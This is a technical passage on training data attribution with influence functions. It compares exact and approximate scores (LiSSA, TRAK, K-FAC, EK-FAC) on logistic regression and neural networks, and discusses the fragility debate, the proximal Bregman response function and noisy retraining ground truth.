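In the score test, both correlations are exactly 1, although every score is 133% too large. In the removal test, the exact and inflated scores both have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.98. For B, the inflated score is closer to the true value than the exact score is, because its two errors partly cancel.

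The inflated scores identify the most helpful email, but they wrongly include A among the emails whose removal would raise the test loss by more than 0.1. Testing the scores for this second use also requires measuring the error in their size, for example as the ratio of predicted to actual effects.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, tests how well a method predicts the effect of leaving out large groups of training examples. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, each usually containing half of it, and trains a model on each. For each subset, the method predicts the change in the output on a test example by adding up the scores of the training examples left out. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs across subsets, averaged over the test examples. Because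 all the subsets have the same size, adding a constant to every score does not change the LDS.

If removal effects added up and retraining involved no randomness, the Pearson version of the LDS would equal the Pearson correlation between the scores and the effects of single deletions. The two measures should therefore agree on a convex model whose removal effects are nearly additive, but they can differ widely on a neural network, where retraining is noisy.

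Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much this noise lowers the result. Let r be the variance between training runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average output across subsets. If the tester averages R runs per subset, the measured Pearson correlation is

true correlation / √(1 + r/R)

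For ResNet-9, an image network trained on CIFAR-10, r was 3.43. Even a perfect method would get an LDS of only 0.48 with one training run per subset and 0.77 with five. For two language models, r was 0.19 and 0.39. For a ridge logistic regression fitted to convergence, r is zero, so the same method can get a higher LDS simply because the ground truth is less noisy.

Using few subsets also biases the Spearman correlation towards zero, including for convex models. If predictions and outputs are roughly Gaussian, the formula that Vary and colleagues use implies that a true correlation of 0.5 is underestimated on average by about 0.01 with 50 subsets and 0.09 with four.

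### What each approximation changes

| Approximation | What it does | Does logistic regression expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | Solves for the inverse-Hessian-vector product step by step and stops early | Yes |
| LiSSA | Sums a series for the inverse, using random batches, and stops early | Yes |
| Arnoldi | Inverts the Hessian only in its dominant directions | Yes |
| Identity (Grad-Dot, TracIn) | Ignores curvature | Yes |
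| Random projection (TRAK) | Compresses the gradients to a few random dimensions | Yes, but usually with milder compression |
| Gauss–Newton or Fisher matrix | Omits the curvature of the model's outputs | No |
| Block-diagonal | Omits the curvature shared between layers | No |
| K-FAC | Averages inputs and output curvature separately | In part |
| EK-FAC | Corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues but keeps its eigenvectors | In part |

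### Solvers and flat directions

The example of two pixels that are usually dark together shows how the solvers go wrong. The exact weighted similarity was −0.26, the sum of 0.24 from the steep direction (curvature 19) and −0.50 from the flat one (curvature 1). The approximate methods give these values:

| Method | Weighted similarity |
|---|---|
| Exact inverse | −0.26 |
| Conjugate gradients, one step | 0.23 |
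| Conjugate gradients, two steps | −0.26 |
| LiSSA, 10 updates | 0.02 |
| LiSSA, 100 updates | −0.26 |
| Arnoldi, one direction | 0.24 |
| Identity | 4.00 |

Apart from rounding, conjugate gradients reaches the exact answer in at most as many steps as there are parameters, which is two here.

Koh and Liang's stochastic solver is based on LiSSA, which first scales the Hessian so that its largest eigenvalue is below 1 (the table divides it by 20 and leaves out the sampling noise). In a direction with scaled curvature c, J updates recover a fraction 1 − (1 − c)^(J+1) of the answer. Ten updates recover 99.95% when c = 0.5, but 500 updates recover only 39% when c = 0.001. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes early stopping as hidden damping because, like explicit damping, it shrinks the answer most in flat directions.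 The random batches also add noise, and Fisher and colleagues suggest that newer stochastic solvers, which reduce this noise as they run, could be competitive.

Arnoldi repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian to find the dominant directions and ignores the rest. The inverse Hessian is largest in the flat directions, so the omitted terms may matter most.

A strong ridge penalty removes the directions in which the loss is very flat, so all three solvers look accurate. Koh and Liang's solver matched refits of a penalised model trained on digits, but that is weak evidence that it would be accurate on a network whose loss has much flatter directions. A more demanding test would use a convex model with a spread of curvatures similar to the network's.

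### Ignoring or compressing the gradients' geometry

Grad-Dot is the dot product of the test and training gradients at the final parameters. Grad-Cos is the same product after both gradients are scaled to unit length. Deng and colleagues point out that this scaling makes every example's self-influence equal to 1, so self-influence cannot help to find wrong labels. TracIn sums the gradient dot products over several checkpoints saved during training, weighting each by the optimiser's step size. None of these three scores uses the Hessian, and Koh and Liang's comparison of 1s and 7s has already shown how badly a score can do without it.

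Representer point selection (RPS) divides a prediction among the training examples. In a ridge-regularised model, the gradients of the losses and the penalty cancel at the minimum, so each example contributes minus its loss gradient divided by λ to the fitted parameter θ̂. For the three emails, the contributions are 0.399 + 0.612 − 0.601 = 0.410, which equals θ̂. A contributes 0.399, but removing it lowers θ by only 0.186 because refitting changes the other contributions. Using RPS to estimate the effect of removing an example is equivalent to keeping only the penalty's part of the Hessian.

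TRAK multiplies the gradients by a random matrix to compress them from d dimensions to k, then computes the curvature in those k dimensions. This is equivalent to letting the parameters move only within a random k-dimensional subspace. If the curvature is equal in all directions, an example's influence on itself shrinks to about k/d of its original value, and its influence on unrelated examples shrinks to about √(k/d). Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) derive these rates under broader conditions in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. When k is a quarter of d, the large self-influences shrink to a quarter of their original size but the small influences on unrelated examples shrink only to half, so the two are harder to tell apart.

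Tong and colleagues measured the damage with a removal test on softmax regression. They reduced each CIFAR-10 photograph to 200 random features, which gave a model with 1,800 parameters, and computed the effects of removing each of 100 training images on 100 test images. For each test image, they checked whether the method found the training image with the largest positive effect:

| Dimensions after projection | Correct top image, out of 100 | Average overlap of the top ten |
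|---|---|---|
| 1,800 (no projection) | 75 | 77% |
| 1,350 | 68 | 58% |
| 900 | 44 | 47% |
| 450 | 26 | 34% |

Even without projection, TRAK missed a quarter of the top images. It measures the log-odds of the correct class and treats them as linear in the parameters. This introduces an error with ten classes, where the log-odds are nonlinear because they depend on the logarithm of a sum over the other nine. A binary test would not have revealed this error, because the log-odds are exactly linear when there are only two classes.

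Tests on small models also tend to use mild compression. Deng and colleagues tried TRAK with up to 2,048 dimensions, which is 26% of the 7,840 parameters in their logistic regression but 0.04% of the 4.83 million in their ResNet-9.

### Errors that one linear layer cannot show

Let u be the model's outputs before the sigmoid or softmax, J their first derivatives with respect to the parameters, and L the second derivatives of the loss with respect to u. The Hessian of one example's loss is then

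∇²ℓ = JᵀLJ + Σ_k (∂ℓ/∂u_k) ∇²u_k

The Gauss–Newton Hessian keeps the JᵀLJ term of the full Hessian and drops the sum containing second derivatives of u. In logistic regression, u = θ·x is linear in θ, so that sum is zero and JᵀLJ = p(1 − p)xxᵀ is the whole Hessian. JᵀLJ is also the whole Hessian for softmax regression when u is the vector of logits.

The Fisher matrix is the average of the gradient times its own transpose when the label is drawn from the model's probabilities. In logistic regression, the gradient is (p − 1)x with probability p and px with probability 1 − p. The average is therefore [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²]xxᵀ, which simplifies to p(1 − p)xxᵀ, the same as the Hessian. Once the penalty is added, replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix causes no error on logistic regression, however large the error would be on a network. *Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using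 the Fisher Information Matrix* (Lev and Wilson, 2026) compares the accuracy of Fisher-based and Hessian-based scores as the data grow, for a wider range of models.

The empirical Fisher matrix differs from the true curvature of the loss because it uses the gradients for the actual labels. For the three emails, the matrix is 0.895 and the curvature is 1.329. TrackStar, one of the methods that Sindlinger and colleagues tested on language models, uses a matrix of this kind, so a test on logistic regression can reveal its error.

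Block-diagonal methods set the curvature between different layers to zero. Logistic regression has only one layer, so this loses nothing. In networks, the Gauss–Newton and block-diagonal approximations can cause large errors that tests on logistic regression don't reveal. *Better Hessians Matter* reports that in an eight-layer network, these two approximations together account for 46% to 85% of the drop in LDS between the full Hessian and K-FAC, depending on the length of training.

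### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The curvature of a layer is the average, over the training examples, of a product of two parts, one from the layer's inputs and one from the curvature of the loss at its outputs. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats the two parts as independent, so it averages each separately and multiplies the averages, which replaces one huge matrix with two small ones. For binary logistic regression, it turns Σp(1 − p)xxᵀ into the average of p(1 − p) times Σxxᵀ. K-FAC is exact for linear regression, where the output curvature is the same for every example, but a test on logistic regression exposes its error because p(1 − p) varies between examples.

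Suppose 40 emails contain only the word "prize", and 39 of them are spam. Another 100 contain only "invoice", and half of them are spam. A logistic regression with no intercept or penalty fits a spam probability of 0.975 for the "prize" emails and 0.5 for the "invoice" emails.

| | "Prize" | "Invoice" |
|---|---|---|
| True curvature | 0.98 | 25.0 |
| K-FAC curvature | 7.42 | 18.6 |
| Predicted change in the word's weight if one spam email is removed, exact | −0.026 | −0.020 |
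| The same prediction with K-FAC | −0.003 | −0.027 |

For a test email that contains both words once, the exact scores rank every spam email with "prize" above every spam email with "invoice". K-FAC reverses this order and makes the "prize" scores one-eighth the size of the "invoice" scores. The model's predictions for emails with "prize" are confident, so those emails contribute little curvature, but K-FAC assumes they contribute the average amount.

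EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and measures the curvature along each one directly. Here each word has its own eigenvector, so EK-FAC is exact. It can fail if two words occur together mainly in emails that the model classifies with near certainty, because those emails may determine the eigenvectors of Σxxᵀ while contributing almost nothing to the Hessian. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) concludes that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA on large models, but its analysis assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are exactly right.

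### The dattri benchmark

Deng and colleagues ran removal tests on a logistic regression and several networks. For 5,000 images from the MNIST set of handwritten digits, they trained 5,000 leave-one-out versions of the logistic regression and another 5,000 of a small three-layer network. They measured the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual effects on 500 test images. For the LDS, they trained 50 models on random halves of the data. They summarised the results by how far each method beat random scores:

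| Method | Logistic regression, both measures | Small network, leave-one-out | Networks, LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Hessian | Much better | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Conjugate gradients, LiSSA | Much better | Near random | Better |
| Arnoldi | Better | Near random | Near random |
| TracIn, Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos | Better | Near random | Better |
| RPS | Better | Near random | Near random |
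| TRAK | Much better | Near random | Much better |

On logistic regression, influence functions with an explicit Hessian, conjugate gradients or LiSSA did best. TRAK matched them when it averaged over 10 or 50 models, but not when it used only one. Each method's rating was the same on both measures, as expected if the effects of removing training examples are nearly additive and retraining adds little noise.

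On the small network, no method predicted the leave-one-out effects. Most methods also had a much lower LDS than on logistic regression, and TRAK with 50 models had the highest. On ResNet-9, conjugate gradients and LiSSA ran out of time or memory. On ResNet-9 and two generative models, one for music and one for text, only TRAK with an ensemble achieved more than a trivial LDS.

The leave-one-out result is weaker evidence about the methods than it seems. If removal effects add up, their variance across single deletions from 5,000 images is 1,250 times smaller than their variance across random halves. Even if the small network's r were only 0.19, the lowest that Vary and colleagues measured, retraining one network per deletion would give noise with about 240 times the variance of the true effects. A perfect method would then have a correlation of only 0.06 with the measured effects.

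The ensembles also complicate the comparison between convex models and networks. A converged convex model doesn't vary between runs, so an ensemble trained on the same data can only reduce the noise from TRAK's random projections. In this benchmark, though, the ensemble members were also trained on different halves of the data. For a network, averaging also reduces the variation between runs, so TRAK's lead there may come as much from using 50 models as from its formula.

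The benchmark has no score test, and even its explicit-Hessian scores may not be exact because of the damping and brief training described earlier. But conjugate gradients and LiSSA did about as well as the explicit Hessian, which suggests that their solver error was small.

### Newer results on language models

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to measure the LDS:

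| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

MAGIC differentiates through every step of the training run, and SOURCE approximates this by dividing the run into a few segments. EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the final model. No one could have predicted MAGIC's advantage from tests on logistic regression. If the model has a ridge penalty and gradient descent runs to convergence, differentiating through the whole run gives the same derivative as the influence formula, so MAGIC's score equals the exact score.

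Vary and colleagues found an r of 0.39 for a similar GPT-2 task, which would cap the correlation at 0.85 with one independent run per subset. MAGIC's correlation of 0.983 is above that cap, so its retrained models probably repeated the original run's random choices, such as the order of the data. Other details of the set-up matter too. Vary and colleagues got an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC on their version of the task by averaging scores over ten models and outputs over five runs per subset.

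### From accurate on convex models to trustworthy on networks

People who validate a method on logistic regression usually want to use it on a network. The argument that connects the two has three premises:

1. On a convex model, the method's scores match the exact scores.
2. A method that matches the exact scores on a convex model also matches them on a network.
3. On a network, the exact scores predict removal effects.

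If all three hold, the method's scores predict removal effects on a network.

Anyone can check whether approximate scores match exact ones on a convex model by computing both. A removal test like dattri's gives only indirect evidence of a match. How much a match proves depends on the method. For conjugate gradients or LiSSA, it shows that the code works and that the solver ran long enough for that Hessian. For a Gauss–Newton or block-diagonal approximation, the match follows from the algebra, so it would occur even if the approximation were useless on neural networks.

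Results on convex models are therefore least likely to carry over to networks for the methods that scale best. EK-FAC combines the Gauss–Newton and block-diagonal approximations, which cause no error on logistic regression, with a factorisation whose error shows only partly there. Results for iterative solvers are more likely to carry over, but the solvers may need far more steps on a network whose loss has flatter directions. Random projection usually compresses a network's gradients much more than a convex model's. Wang and colleagues found that solver error matters on networks. On a convolutional network, EK-FAC influence scores had an LDS of 0.25, and an ensemble with a more accurate solver reached 0.6, although some of that gain may come from the ensemble.

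Tests on convex models provide no evidence that exact scores predict the effect of removing training examples on a neural network. Bae and colleagues name five sources of error in influence estimates. Three of them disappear on a convex model that has converged and uses no extra damping, leaving solver error and the error from treating a deletion as a small change in the example's weight. Wang and colleagues give some support for the idea that exact scores predict the effect of removal on networks, since their more accurate solutions reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings. But they used a damped Gauss–Newton Hessian, so even these scores are not exact.

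If the whole argument held, the methods that did best on logistic regression should also have done best on networks. In dattri, single-model influence functions beat single-model TRAK on logistic regression, but a TRAK ensemble did best on the small network. The ensemble and the noise may explain much of this reversal, and tests on logistic regression could not have shown the effect of either.

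## Why the agreement breaks down in neural networks

Tests on logistic regression don't show whether exact scores predict the effect of removing a training example from a neural network's training set. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that its Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, and that training has reached that minimum. Networks usually violate all three assumptions, as a spam filter with two weights can illustrate.

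### A spam filter with one hidden unit

Suppose the filter for the three emails multiplies the word count x by a weight a and then by a second weight b. The product ab replaces θ, so the model can represent the same filters as before, but its objective is no longer convex.

Without a penalty, every pair of weights with ab = 0.756 is a minimum. These pairs form a curve along which the objective is flat, so the Hessian has no inverse. A ridge penalty on both weights, with λ = 0.1, leaves two minima, at (0.81, 0.81) and (−0.81, −0.81), which give the same filter. In a larger network, different minima can fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on new inputs, so "the model without this example" could mean any of several models.

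The same penalised objective also curves downward in places. At a = b = 0, its curvature is −0.9 in the direction that increases both weights equally. Any positive λ makes the logistic regression objective strongly convex, but here λ would have to exceed 1 just to remove the negative curvature at that one point. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports that the smallest Hessian eigenvalue of a ResNet, a deep image network, was about −5, while its regularisation was of the order of 0.0001.

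The formula requires only a zero gradient and an invertible Hessian, by the implicit function theorem, so it can apply without convexity. Some small networks even have a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) lists smallest eigenvalues between about 0.0001 and 0.0009 for exact Hessians of regularised networks. But Schioppa and colleagues point out that retraining is not guaranteed to end at the point the formula tracks.

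Where training ends depends on where it starts. Gradient descent from (0.1, 0.2) takes the two-weight filter to the positive minimum, and from (−0.1, −0.2) to the negative one. In larger networks the random order of the data matters as well. Even two runs with the same starting weights and the same data order can drift apart after a deletion. Consider one direction with curvature c, in which the deleted example's gradient is g, and let η be the learning rate. To first order, each step changes the distance d between the two runs to

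(1 − ηc)d + ηg

If c is positive and η is small, d settles at g/c, which is the influence formula. If c is zero, d grows by ηg at every step. If c is −5 and η is 0.01, each step multiplies d by 1.05, so d is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. The curvature of a real network changes during training, so the growth is less regular. In experiments with ResNet and the language model BERT, Schioppa and colleagues found that influence scores predicted the effect of a changed loss for only a limited number of steps.

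Training for most networks also stops before the gradient reaches zero, to save compute or avoid overfitting. Any retraining then mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of training for longer.

### The fragility debate

Koh and Liang tested a convolutional network, although they knew that their theory did not cover networks. It had 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits for 500,000 steps. It had not converged, since another 500,000 steps, each using the full training set, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01. They removed the 100 training images with the largest scores one at a time, each time training for 30,000 more steps from the existing weights. Predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86.

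That result encouraged people to use influence functions on networks, but it came from one very small network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested many more. They started with the Iris data (150 flowers, four measurements each), for which they could compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between the scores and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay (a ridge penalty). Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, and after they added damping of 0.001 the correlation was 0.508. The scores also became less accurate as they made the network deeper or wider. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

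On image data, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest influence on it. The rank correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
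| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The networks get deeper from top to bottom. Weight decay helped on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 two of the four networks did better without it. Each figure is based on only one test image and 40 training images, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little. Correlations varied widely across test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 for a small convolutional network like Koh and Liang's. They were also much lower for training images with modest scores than for the top 100, the group on which Koh and Liang had reported their result.

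On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues suspected that the ground truth was unreliable. When they trained the original network for two more passes through the data without removing any images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues argued that the tests themselves caused part of the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. They also objected to judging scores by rank correlation, because it was about 0.85 both in a case where the scores tracked the true effects closely and in one where they did not. Finally, they objected to retraining from the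 existing weights. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated sharply on MNIST, which suggested that the MNIST network was leaving the minimum where it had started.

The Iris result is a weaker rebuttal than it appears, because Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer and computed scores only for its weights. With the lower layers fixed, the top layer is a softmax regression, which is convex, so it is not surprising that depth made little difference. On larger data sets, they too found poor correlations for everything except a small fully connected network. They concluded that the usual tests are flawed but could not say exactly where or why.

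### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues gave a more precise account in 2022. They went from full retraining to the influence estimate through a series of intermediate procedures, changing one thing at each step, and measured how much the result changed each time.

The chain also works on the original one-parameter spam filter. Suppose someone stops training at θ = 0.2, before reaching the minimum at 0.410, and then estimates the effect of removing C, the legitimate email. The ridge penalty and the damping are both 1.

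| Procedure, without C | Change in θ from 0.2 | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch to convergence | 0.5148 | |
| Train from 0.2 to convergence | 0.5148 | Warm-start gap: 0 |
| Add a penalty for moving away from 0.2 | 0.3384 | Proximity gap: 0.1764 |
| Also treat 0.2 as if it were the minimum | 0.1737 | Non-convergence gap: 0.1647 |
| Replace the result with a linear estimate | 0.1591 | Linearisation error: 0.0146 |
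| Stop the LiSSA solver after five updates | 0.1466 | Solver error: 0.0125 |

The **warm-start gap** is the difference, after an example is removed, between training from scratch and continuing from the trained weights. It is zero here because the ridge penalty leaves only one minimum. Without the penalty, it can be nonzero. Suppose only one training email, a spam message, contains the word "lottery", and training raises that word's weight from 0 to 2. With that email removed, no remaining email affects the weight. Training from scratch leaves it at 0 and continuing from the trained weights leaves it at 2, so the two filters score later emails containing "lottery" differently.

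The **proximity gap** comes from damping. Adding δ to the diagonal of the Hessian has the same effect as penalising the squared distance from the trained weights, so the damped score predicts a smaller shift.

The **non-convergence gap** comes from stopping training early. Of the 0.5148 in the first row, 0.2097 is the distance θ would have moved if training had continued with all three emails, and the remaining 0.3051 is due to removing C. An influence score leaves out the effect of the unfinished training, and Bae and colleagues argue that this makes it more useful than retraining for measuring what one example contributed.

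**Linearisation error** comes from using the initial rate of change to estimate the effect of a full deletion. **Solver error** comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product inexactly. Bae and colleagues reserve the word "error" for these two because the other three gaps are differences between the questions being asked.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The fourth row of the table is an example of what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In words, it is the result of adjusting the trained network to do worse on one example while keeping its predictions on the training data, and its weights, close to what they were. Write θˢ for the trained weights, converged or not, uᵢ(θ) for the network's outputs on training example i, and ℓ for the loss on the removed example. On the scale of a summed objective, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

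Σᵢ Dᵢ(uᵢ(θ), uᵢ(θˢ)) − ℓ(θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The function Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new outputs u lies above its tangent at the old outputs uˢ:

Dᵢ(u, uˢ) = ℓᵢ(u) − ℓᵢ(uˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(uˢ)ᵀ(u − uˢ)

For the logistic loss, the true label cancels out of this expression. The remainder penalises any departure from the old predicted probability, as if the network's predictions had replaced the labels. Every Dᵢ is zero at θˢ and never negative, so without the −ℓ term, θˢ would be the exact minimum no matter how early training stopped.

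Differentiating this objective as before gives the rate (G + δI)⁻¹∇ℓ(θˢ), where G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian and I is the identity matrix. G omits a term of the full Hessian that is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. That slope is zero for every Dᵢ at θˢ, so the omitted term is zero here. The damped Gauss–Newton score is therefore the exact derivative for the PBRF, but only an approximation to the derivative for retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026) adopts this interpretation for language models.

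### Logistic regression and networks compared

Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from each of several models. They measured every gap and error as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data:

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical data sets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
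| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The logistic regressions, which serve as the control, were trained to convergence with a ridge penalty of 0.01 and damping of 0.001, both on the scale of an averaged loss. The ridge penalty keeps the curvature at 0.01 or more in every direction, so damping can shrink the predicted shift by at most an eleventh. The zeros partly reflect how little one deletion changes such a model. Bae and colleagues published stronger evidence, a correlation of 0.999 between predicted and actual changes in test loss on logistic regression.

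For the networks, the first three columns account for nearly all of the disagreement. A multilayer perceptron is a network of fully connected layers, and these had no ridge penalty at all, only damping of 0.001 in the scores. The next table shows the correlation between influence scores on MNIST and three possible ground truths, with rank correlations in brackets:

| Network | PBRF | Retraining from trained weights | Retraining from scratch |
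|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.22 (0.35) | −0.55 (0.01) |
| LeNet | 0.93 (0.52) | 0.32 (0.25) | −0.19 (0.12) |
| AlexNet | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.51 (0.58) | −0.16 (−0.08) |
| VGG13 | 0.98 (0.77) | −0.28 (−0.51) | 0.45 (−0.07) |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.02 (0.09) | 0.09 (−0.06) |

The scores had no clear relation to the results of retraining from scratch, so the −0.55 does not mean that they had the effects backwards. The rank correlation for the same network is 0.01, so a few extreme points probably produced the negative value, and an appendix gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. The scores agree much better with the PBRF, but unevenly, as LeNet's rank correlation of 0.52 shows.

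To isolate the effect of extra training, Bae and colleagues continued training each multilayer perceptron twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference. Across four data sets, this difference had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence scores, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary retraining from the trained weights. Much of the mismatch with ordinary retraining therefore came from training for longer.

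Some of these results are relevant to the fragility debate. Stronger weight decay reduced the discrepancy from all five sources, which is consistent with what Basu and colleagues found on Iris. Greater width reduced the linearisation error, but depth had no strong effect.

### Why damping is not ridge

Ridge and damping both add a positive constant to the diagonal of the Hessian. The ridge penalty pulls the parameters towards zero during training, including when someone refits the model without an example. Damping pulls the parameters towards the trained weights in the calculation of the score, but not during retraining.

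The three-email example shows how much this matters, this time with converged fits. With a ridge penalty of 2 and no damping, the formula predicts that removing C will raise θ by 0.168, and refitting raises it by 0.184. With a ridge penalty of 1 and damping of 1, the formula predicts an increase of 0.181, but refitting raises θ by 0.305. Both cases add the same constant to the loss curvature, but the prediction is 9% too small in the first and 41% too small in the second.

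The problem is worse in a network because many directions are nearly flat. Where the loss has no curvature, the size of the predicted shift depends entirely on the damping δ, a value chosen for numerical convenience. Negative curvature makes δ harder to choose. Damping of 0.01 turns an eigenvalue of −5 into −4.99, which still gives the predicted shift the wrong sign for a minimum. Damping above 5 would fix the sign but overwhelm most of the other curvature. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, avoids this tradeoff. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes that matrix with damping as the usual remedy.

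Damping can also distort comparisons between solvers. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradients. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used a different damping strength for each solver.

### Failure, or a different question?

Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. Bae and colleagues replied that the scores accurately estimate a different quantity, namely how the trained network would respond to a local adjustment.

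The measurements favour the second explanation of the mismatch. If the scores were poor estimates of everything, the linearisation and solver errors would be large, but for most of these networks they were tiny. The scores agree well with the PBRF partly because Bae and colleagues designed it so that the influence formula would be its derivative, which leaves only two sources of error. The agreement also depends on δ, because stronger damping keeps the weights closer to θˢ. This improves the agreement but moves the PBRF further from retraining. As δ grows very large, the curvature stops mattering and the scores become proportional to Grad-Dot, the dot product of the two gradients. A high correlation with the PBRF shows that the score was computed accurately, but whether the score is useful depends on the application.

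Influence scores can help find suspicious training data without matching the true effect of removing it. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST images and ranked the images by self-influence. Checking the top 20% found more than 80% of the mislabelled images, whether the ranking came from the PBRF or from influence scores. They compared this only with checking images at random. Ranking by training loss would have been a stronger baseline.

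Influence scores also remain useful for correcting a trained model, because the correction is a local adjustment. Schioppa and colleagues fixed wrong predictions by taking a few gradient steps on influential examples. The scores are less reliable for finding the data behind a behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without the sentences that carried a particular grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew where the model had learned it. The examples with high scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

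Other uses depend on what a newly trained model would do. A developer may want to know whether dropping a data source will remove an unwanted behaviour from the next version, or a data owner may want payment in proportion to how much worse the model would be without their work. The PBRF cannot be used to predict either outcome because it keeps most of what the existing network has learned. Developers can still use scores to pick candidate data for removal, and correlations are often better for groups of examples than for single deletions, but they need to check any such decision by retraining.

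## What serves as ground truth when no exact answer exists

Refitting a logistic regression without an example gives the effect of removing it, to the precision of the optimiser. Retraining a network gives only one of the many models that the same data could have produced, because the result also depends on the seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* reports that noise from the starting weights and the batches often overshadows the influence of a single example. Researchers can average over many seeds, remove more data at once, or fix the seed, but each of these references measures a different quantity.

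### How many retrainings one deletion needs

Suppose deleting an example changes a network's output by s on average, and the output varies between seeds with standard deviation σ. If we train R networks with the example and R without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/R). Reducing that error to half of s requires R = 8σ²/s². If s is a tenth of σ, R is 800. The 800 networks trained on all the data can be reused for every deletion, but each deletion requires training another 800 without the example.

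Removing a larger group strengthens the signal without adding much noise, so the linear datamodeling score (LDS) usually compares models trained on random halves of the data. Vary and colleagues measured a noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43 for ResNet-9 on random halves. If removal effects are additive, the ratio for deleting one of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would be about 43,000. Even a perfect method would reach a correlation of 0.9 with the measured effects only after about 180,000 retrainings per deleted image.

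Training on half the data gives a stronger signal, but the resulting network is far from the full-data network at which a method computes its scores. The test therefore also penalises the method for extrapolating that far.

### Influence on a distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data. An example's influence is the change in this distribution when the example is removed. This change can be measured by the difference in mean output, the difference in output variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

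They argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". To show this, they trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, using 500 seeds. They deleted four training examples, one at a time, and retrained with 500 seeds after each deletion. They predicted the effects by differentiating through the original training runs. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual runs, but approached 0.9 for averages over hundreds of seeds. This is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from four deletions and one test input. With four points, unrelated Gaussian quantities have a correlation above 0.9 one time in twenty. But the result is what the noise calculation predicts for a data set of about a thousand examples.

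The same paper gives a reason to expect influence scores to work without convexity. Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume that the learning rate shrinks suitably, training settles at local minima, and the deleted example's gradient has no component along directions in which the loss is flat. They prove that the derivative through the training run then converges to the influence formula, apart from a possible shift along the flat directions. The formula uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores the flat directions and inverts the curvature in the others. Adding the predicted change in parameters to each trained network therefore gives an approximate sample of the networks that retraining without the example would produce.

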